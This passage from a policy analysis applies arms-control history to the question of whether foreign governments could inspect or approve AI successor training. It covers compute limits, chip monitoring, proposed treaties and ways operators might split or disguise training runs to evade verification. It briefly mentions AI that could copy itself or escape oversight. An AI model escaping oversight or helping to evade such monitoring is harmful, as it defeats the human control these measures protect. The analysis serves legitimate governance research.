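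Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on 24 technologies in 29 episodes, including failed talks, and by their own judgment 23 episodes strongly supported it. Some of the 23 are weaker evidence than others. The absence of any agreement limiting motor vehicles, for example, could have many explanations. Changes over time in a single technology are more persuasive. In 1964 a proposed American-Soviet freeze on missiles failed because missiles were hard to tell from space rockets and the Soviet Union rejected inspections. By the early 1970s only the missiles were kept in silos, which made the two easier to tell apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. The two explanations may both be right, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasized the differences between missiles and space rockets.

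These theories explain inspection better than approval. The Montreal Protocol's members could refuse the United States the use of a chemical without inspecting any factories, so the United States risked losing the chemical but not revealing secrets. The theories also assume that both sides want some deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals have to be open to an agreement before the details of verification matter.

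### Telling work apart and shielding secrets

Distinguishability helped in the missile treaties, where inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring it. The biological talks lacked it and failed. Nuclear safeguards are the main counterexample to treating it as a requirement. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons accepts inspectors, even though the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of a country's forces. The West German officials who worried about industrial espionage in 1967 did not mention wider military secrets, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they had no bomb program.

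Negotiators can also make violations easier to recognize. The Baruch Plan would have made any national uranium mine illegal, and the Iran deal banned every type of centrifuge it did not name. However, such rules also forbid harmless work.

Managed access made the chemical weapons treaty acceptable to American agencies and companies, and New START relied on covers over warheads. Soviet leaders accepted inspection in the INF talks partly because the procedures had improved. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders had also concluded that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. Vaynman and Volpe write that ending the INF inspections after a set period limited what each side could learn.

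But the biological protocol also let hosts control access, and the United States still rejected it. Shielding works poorly when the thing inspectors need to sample is itself the secret, as with a drug company's microbe. An international inspectorate could in principle limit its reports to whether a state was complying, but the state would have to trust that its rivals had no spies on the staff, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

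### What the state gives up and what it gets

States have often accepted limits on things they no longer needed much, such as very large nuclear tests and the American chemical stockpile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence against that view, because the Soviet Union gave up new missiles under it, though it got American missiles removed from Europe in return. States may also refuse agreements that require them to give up little, as the United States did with the biological protocol and the test ban.

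Nearly every agreement that took effect either had reciprocal terms or compensated the states that accepted unequal ones. The missile treaties applied similar rules to both sides. West Germany, Iran and the poorer members of the Montreal Protocol accepted unequal terms and received something in return. The Baruch Plan, which failed, offered the Soviet Union no comparable benefit while the United States kept its bombs. But the biological protocol had equal terms and still failed. This condition is also hard to disprove, because a historian who looks for a compensating benefit will usually find one.

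Whether outsiders control something a state needs better explains why some states accepted outside approval and others only inspection. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Iran each wanted something that only outsiders could give, and each let them approve or block important military or nuclear work. The superpowers did not depend on each other in this way, and they accepted only inspection. Russia let other governments decide whether it could convert its old chemical weapons plants, and the United States let them limit its methyl bromide, but neither country's military strength was at stake. So a state seems most likely to accept outside approval when it depends on the outsiders who give it or has little to lose if they refuse.

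A state may break an agreement even when it needs what the other side has promised. North Korea needed the oil and reactors that the United States had promised in 1994, but it still built a nuclear weapon.

### Industry, crises and exits

Industry mattered most where private companies owned the sites or made the product. Chemical companies backed the chemical weapons treaty and, once they had substitutes to sell, the phase-out of CFCs, while drug companies opposed the biological protocol. Methyl bromide is a counterexample, because the United States kept to the approved amounts even though growers and producers opposed the phase-out, though generous exemptions helped. Missile makers appear little in the record of the missile treaties, where governments were the only customers.

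The evidence that crises lead states to accept outside authority is weaker. Iraq's hidden nuclear program led to stronger safeguards, and alarm about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. But the Baruch Plan failed a year after Hiroshima, and the 1964 missile freeze failed less than two years after the Cuban missile crisis. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, points instead to political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader. That fits Gorbachev in the INF talks and Rouhani in Iran. New leaders can also end agreements, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

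A right to leave an agreement probably makes governments less afraid to sign it. But many agreements include that right, so it explains little about why states accepted some and refused others. In Helfer's sample, states also joined many security agreements that had no exit clause.

### What the Uppsala database adds

Eight cases are few, so a larger collection is a useful check. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. They released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analyzing it, and several teams published short reports. These analyses were quick, and they measure oversight and inspection more than outside approval.

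*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, reports that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements in its database have no oversight. It counts 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Who does the inspecting depends heavily on how many states have joined the treaty. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral ones. Two governments can inspect each other, but mutual inspection would be hard to organize among a hundred. An international inspector's findings are also harder for a government to dismiss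 as a rival's propaganda.

Inspected states do not seem to have gained stronger protections in return for closer monitoring. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, based on the same 128 agreements, reports that monitoring powers and compliance burdens tend to rise together, but the right to challenge a finding lags behind.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. START scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The paper attributes the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand inspection. That explanation fits the American-Soviet treaties well, but not the Iran deal, which scored 48.8 although only Iran had to admit inspectors. In that case, sanctions relief seems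 to have taken the place of symmetry.

Intrusive inspection also does not appear to deter states from ratifying treaties. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. But the study could include only concluded agreements. The United States rejected the biological protocol before there was anything to sign, so its objection to the protocol's inspections could not affect the result.

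### Did states promise only what was easy?

The same problem affects the record of compliance, because governments choose what to promise and may promise little more than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replying to a group of scholars who argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They describe a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras play just as accurately after losing three-quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

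Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as the distance between what it requires and what a state would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can enforce a 5 percent reduction. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't enforce a reduction of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

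They consider several well-known agreements shallow. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, and most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. Much of the record in the eight cases fits this pattern too.

One reply is that some of the agreements were deep. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and START required real cuts, but they doubt the comparison because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. This reason is weaker for the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. Iran's promise to run only about a quarter of its centrifuges was also deep, and it came with a strong threat of renewed sanctions, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

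A promise can also become harder to keep after a state makes it. Downs and colleagues judged the Montreal Protocol by its rules on CFCs, nine years before the methyl bromide ban took effect. That ban was much harder for the United States to accept, but the exemptions from it ended after 2016. The eight cases also include refusals, so the conditions are not drawn only from treaties that states found easy to accept.

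The objection is harder to answer for outside approval. The WEU council and the Montreal Protocol's members rarely refused requests, so their records don't show whether a state would obey a refusal that harmed its interests. The best evidence that one would comes from Japan and South Korea, which kept to American limits that held back their civilian programs, though both depended on the United States for protection.

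## What has been proposed for AI successor training

Most plans for slowing successor training would leave the decision with AI companies or their own governments. Several call for international cooperation, but very few would let a foreign government or an international body stop a training run. The plans range from shared standards to inspection by an international agency to a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and let American and Chinese inspectors refuse smaller ones.

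### Calls for coordination

The companies closest to successor training have asked for a way to slow it but have not settled who would make the final decision. The verification that Anthropic called for in June 2026 would probably require some right of inspection. Altman and Pachocki did not say whether the international organization they proposed that month could order a company to stop or would only help governments agree to do so.

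*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only for tools, so people with very different views on outside approval could sign it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs went a little further and called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Under compatible approaches, each government would still apply the rules to its own companies.

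### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts with much the same access as employees, who would check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and in October agreed to assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

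A second essay turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, set out five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model (one of the most capable) entered training or internal use.
- The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its internal training.
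- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle deals most directly with successor training because it limits what one generation of AI may do to build the next. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a "qualified agency" could extend it substantially.

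Embedded evaluators and national regulators are outsiders to the company but not to the state, so these proposals would not give any foreign government the right to inspect American training, let alone veto it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which does not apply to safety and security work. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). METR had found in the month of that decision that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

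Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, since people and older models could keep improving AI during each wait.

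### Belfield's AI agency and chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes adding international inspection to national approval. The plan starts with national rules for models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually 10^26 at the time. Companies would at first only notify their government of a large training run. Later they would have to submit evidence that it was acceptably safe, and eventually they might have to wait for a regulator's approval.

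An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that countries applied them, at first remotely and perhaps later by sending auditors into data centers. It would also help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. National regulators would still decide which training runs could go ahead.

Belfield would enforce this through a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulations. For a country that cannot make such chips, this requirement would come close to an outside veto over large training runs. The agreement would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

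The last part of the plan would be a joint project by the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models. Like the Baruch Plan, it would involve shared ownership, but only among allies.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that software is intangible and therefore much harder to control than uranium. Belfield answers that training is quite tangible, because it needs enormous data centers and chips from a few suppliers. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive good on nuclear export lists has between six and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if AI could advance without increasing amounts of computing power.

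### A treaty with American and Chinese inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, has gone furthest in proposing outside approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty intended to halt AI development before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and before AI can automate AI research.

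| Training compute | Rule for new models |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10^23 operations. These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The exemptions could cover work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

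A training run in the middle range would go like this:

1. The state reports the run in advance, estimates its size, and lets the treaty's technical staff examine all the code and data.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China visit the site and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Both countries' inspectors give written approval. Either can refuse or demand changes.
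4. During training, the technical staff can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities or behavior look dangerous.

These rules would apply to every member, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. A French company would need the consent of two foreign governments, while France would have no vote unless the council expanded. The council would also approve challenge inspections. Since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

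To make secret training difficult, the draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small operator could therefore pass the approval threshold unnoticed, but would take very long to reach the threshold for the ban.

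The draft treaty also restricts research, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval. The treaty would ban or monitor work on better general-purpose training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips.

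The plan focuses more on new models than on what existing ones do. It acknowledges that monitoring AI systems already in use would be more intrusive, and it says that, as of 2025, those systems were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research. The plan also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

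### What governments have accepted

No government appears to have accepted foreign inspection or approval of AI training. Britain and the United States came a little closer in 2024, when their AI safety institutes agreed to test at least one model together, but that model was to be already available to the public.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei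 signed it but called it only "a start".

The US government has more power over releases than the accord suggests. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release. The signed order allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land.

The order says it does not require licenses. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. These interventions restricted who could use finished models but did not give Washington a general power to approve training. A company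 can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Congress is considering stronger rules, none of which had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to limit capability growth could apply more directly to successor training, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Both proposals would create an American regulator and give foreign governments no say.

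After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could give each government information about the other's accidents, but it would not give either a right to inspect.

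The two presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

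### Why approval has to start at home

A government's promise that its companies will wait for foreign consent is useful only if the government can make them wait. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore requires each member to stop everyone within its borders from breaking the training limits. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions similarly relied on the EPA to license American companies.

The United States has no comparable licensing law for AI training. A president could agree with China that large training runs need joint approval, but an American company ordered to stop a run might challenge the order in court. An executive order would also give a foreign government little assurance, because a later president could revoke it. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

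National rules would also let foreign inspectors compare a company's safety evidence with what its regulator had approved, or ask why two countries had treated similar training runs differently. This is why Belfield puts national regulation before the international agency. Lehane makes a more political argument, that the United States needs credible standards of its own before it can lead other countries.

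The United States would not have to create an AI regulator before joining a treaty. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the law implementing it the next year. Congress could likewise create an AI regulator as part of carrying out a treaty, as long as the regulator had its powers before the treaty's obligations took effect.

### The case against outside approval

The most common objection is that a country that waits for permission could lose to one that doesn't. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump refused to sign the first version of the June order, even though its review was voluntary and domestic, because he did not want anything to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China. A government that hesitates over such a review is unlikely to welcome one by China.

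Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait applied only to American companies, each wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, though less if other research continued. A rule that bound both sides would avoid much of this loss. But Scher and colleagues admit that even their treaty would give up the American lead, because the United States would no longer be advancing while China tried to catch up.

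Joint approval also gives a rival something to bargain with. China could delay an American training run to win a concession on trade, or because its own companies needed time. The draft treaty limits this danger by banning the largest runs, so the two governments would argue over smaller models. A country that expected to stay ahead would give up more under the ban than under joint approval.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He wants to restrict China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. On this view, the United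 States can slow its own companies somewhat without giving China a veto.

Opponents also worry that a body that decides which AI systems may exist, monitors the world's data centers and keeps track of researchers would be very powerful. They ask who would control it, and a government could use the same tools against its critics. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization, but they warn against leaving AI under the control of a few companies, governments or individuals.

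Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for some public control over AI companies, but a weaker one for giving that control to two governments, especially for people in countries with no vote.

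## Whether the conditions hold for AI successor training

None of the eight conditions fully holds for successor training, though governments could create several of the missing ones. The table shows the status of each condition as of December 2026.

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Observers can tell forbidden work from permitted work | Partly for large training runs, hardly at all for small experiments |
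| The state gives up little that it still wants | No, for either the United States or China |
| The terms are reciprocal, or someone pays for the inequality | Governments could arrange this, but equal rules would favor whoever is ahead |
| Outsiders control something the state needs | Yes for chip importers, partly for China, hardly for the United States |
| The state can shield its secrets | Not yet, but engineers could make it possible |
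| Industry gains from the agreement, or the agreement protects it | Partly |
| A shared fear or a crisis pushes governments to act | Yes among American developers, but the evidence from Beijing is thin |
| The state can leave | Easy to arrange, but a state that left could resume training almost at once |

### What outsiders could see

A cluster of thousands of AI chips is hard to hide because, as Daley notes, it needs a lot of power and cooling. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same cluster can train a new model, answer customers' questions and do intelligence or military work.

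*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that measuring power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

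Successor training would be harder to detect than a single large training run. An AI system designing its successor would probably test many ideas in small experiments before a large run. Human researchers already work this way, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. A rule that counts each run separately would miss most of this work, though it could still catch the large run at the end.

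Developers could also split a large training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centers with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out such a run. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers.

### What happens to a fixed compute limit

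A limit on training compute weakens as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by fitting a simple model to AI systems' test scores:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *b* stands for the quality of the training methods, and as it rises, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, *k* is estimated at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

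Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, because a model trained with that much compute is dangerous today. A developer could match that model with 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and 4.6 × 10^23 after three, which is less than half a percent of the original amount. None of these later runs would need approval.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, and other estimates lead to very different conclusions about how long a limit would last.

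| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the compute needed to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The lowest rate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added only about 30 percent a year since 2018. This is better read as a floor, because it leaves out other kinds of progress. The threefold rate is the older estimate behind the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at how little compute later developers needed to match an existing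 capability. Catching up is usually easier than reaching a capability first, but a treaty has to account for followers too.

Even a perfectly enforced freeze on the size of training runs would not stop progress. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. On those figures, a freeze would slow progress by a little less than half. It would slow progress more if it also restricted the experiments researchers use to find better methods.

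Developers have already shown that they can build leading models below the most commonly proposed limit. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's publication of training data with some of Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

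backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous forum post, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but a 10^26 limit would still miss models near the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point in remarks that 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported in Chinese. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use 10^25 instead. At a sixfold yearly gain, that change buys about 15 months.

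Negotiators could lower the limit every year, much as the Montreal Protocol's members reviewed exemptions annually. But a lower limit would cover more ordinary work, and more countries would have enough chips to exceed it.

Another option is to measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

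In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how a company divides its computing instead. In their example, work on new capabilities falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent during a slowdown. Such an audit suits successor training better because small experiments count toward the total. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors would have to see what each computing job was for, and companies guard that information closely.

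### Inspection time and training time

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can have five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. The inspection then lasts up to three and a half days. Whether that is fast enough for AI depends on the size of the training run and the number of chips it uses.

The times below are for chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that reach an assumed 40 percent of that speed in training.

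| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

The chemical inspection timetable would work for the longest of these runs, because inspectors would arrive in time to examine the training while it was still going on. But a developer with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations before inspectors entered the site. The runs that matter would also become shorter as methods improve.

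Chemical inspectors can tolerate delay because nerve agents leave lasting traces. After an AI training run, however, the chips are used for other work and staff can copy the finished model. Daley argues that a system that discovers a forbidden run only after this has happened still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

The problem is smaller for declared runs, because a developer that needs outside approval has to wait for it. To catch undeclared runs, monitors would need to be on site already, as American inspectors were at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant. Those inspectors only had to look for large objects leaving the plant, while monitors of AI training would need continuous information about what happens inside the facility.

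### The dispute over verification

Baker argued in 2023 that monitors could get that information and that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than the verification states have already managed in nuclear arms control.

Baker considered secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent as obstacles to inspecting data centers. Governments might have to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all already disclose their nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Rough calculations suggested that inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Nobody yet has the authority to inspect them, but every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's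 intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

The record Baker cites is encouraging because the strongest nuclear verification system of each type has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did fail. However, that record can't include undiscovered violations. Baker's conclusion also depends on chips that can show how they have been used without revealing code or data, and on rules that cover only large-scale work. It doesn't cover whether governments would want a treaty.

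Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, later set out six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

1. security features inside the chips;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things such as power use;
4. programs for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

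The layers are largely independent, so a cheating government would have to defeat several at once. The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could provide much better evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a government could evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

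Inspectors would not have to wait for all this technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace it, since people can already count chips and install cameras. They also suggest limiting how much data can leave a small group of perhaps 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not be efficiently combined with others for a large training run. At the speeds assumed above, 128 chips on their own would need more than seven months for a run of 10^24 operations. Inspectors could check the limit without reading any code. This is a promising way to make permitted work look different from forbidden work, though it would not stop small experiments.

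Ansari is less hopeful, concluding after rating 20 hardware mechanisms that those a treaty would need most are also the least developed. For example, meters inside chips to count operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 19,000-fold in five and a half years, the shortest total time in that estimate. A trend extended that far deserves little weight, but the first version of such a system might well arrive too late for the limit it was meant to enforce. Devices that operators can add to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

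Another objection, from Daley, is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could gather its computing power for an emergency. Rivals could store those reports and analyze them later with better AI. A government that fears this will share less, so its rival will be less certain and inclined to demand more. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite this uncertainty to argue that nobody can verify it at all.

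Baker's comparison with missile bases only partly answers this. A base's location is a single fact that its owner can weigh before disclosing it, whereas continuous records may reveal things nobody foresees. But Daley does not show that governments would find the risk unacceptable, and American and Soviet leaders took comparable risks in 1987. To reduce the risk, Daley proposes testing what each monitoring method reveals before negotiators commit to it, and letting the inspected side check what monitors collect and keep. Daley says that whether this would work against a state is conjecture.

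Companies' secrets raise the same difficulty. An inspector who learned an efficient training method, or copied a model, might take most of what a developer had spent years creating. AI is more like the drug companies' microbes than the equipment that chemical inspectors let their hosts cover. But companies may be willing to reveal more than they used to. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing figures on training compute was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

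### What a lead is worth

Both the United States and China would be limiting something they badly want. Daley thinks even an agreement to warn each other of large training runs is plausible only if neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. If the first country to automate AI research could gain a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to let its rival watch.

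Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes Washington as divided over self-improving AI. Anthropic and many supporters of export controls think the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing. Jensen Huang, until recently the chief executive of Nvidia, and others treat self-improving AI as another step in ordinary development.

Neither view is very favorable to a treaty. If the first group is right, an agreement would be most valuable when the leader was most tempted to refuse it. If Huang is right, governments would give up less by signing an agreement, but they would also see less need for one.

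The evidence so far suggests that leads in what models can do are short. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. But people still did most of the research during that period, so the finding may be a poor guide to how long leads will last once AI does it.

### Equal rules for unequal countries

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could still make a deal. Restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. They do not need to share values, because neither would benefit from losing control of AI that can copy itself or escape oversight. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow specified work when those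 signs appear. Verification would not have to be perfect as long as cheating was risky and expensive enough.

This avoids negotiating a permanent speed limit. But the same rule can affect two countries differently. If both stop when the United States is ahead, it stays ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept permanent second place.

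The nuclear record supports that premise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 Townhall opinion column, the writer recalls raising American-Soviet arms control with a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well" for the Soviets. One remark is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it suggests that Americans should not assume the precedent appeals to China.

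A deal could compensate China for being behind by letting it catch up to an agreed level before both countries stopped, or by giving it more access to advanced chips. Either would reduce the American lead, so the United States would agree only if it valued Chinese restraint more than the part of the lead it gave up.

### Chips as payment or pressure

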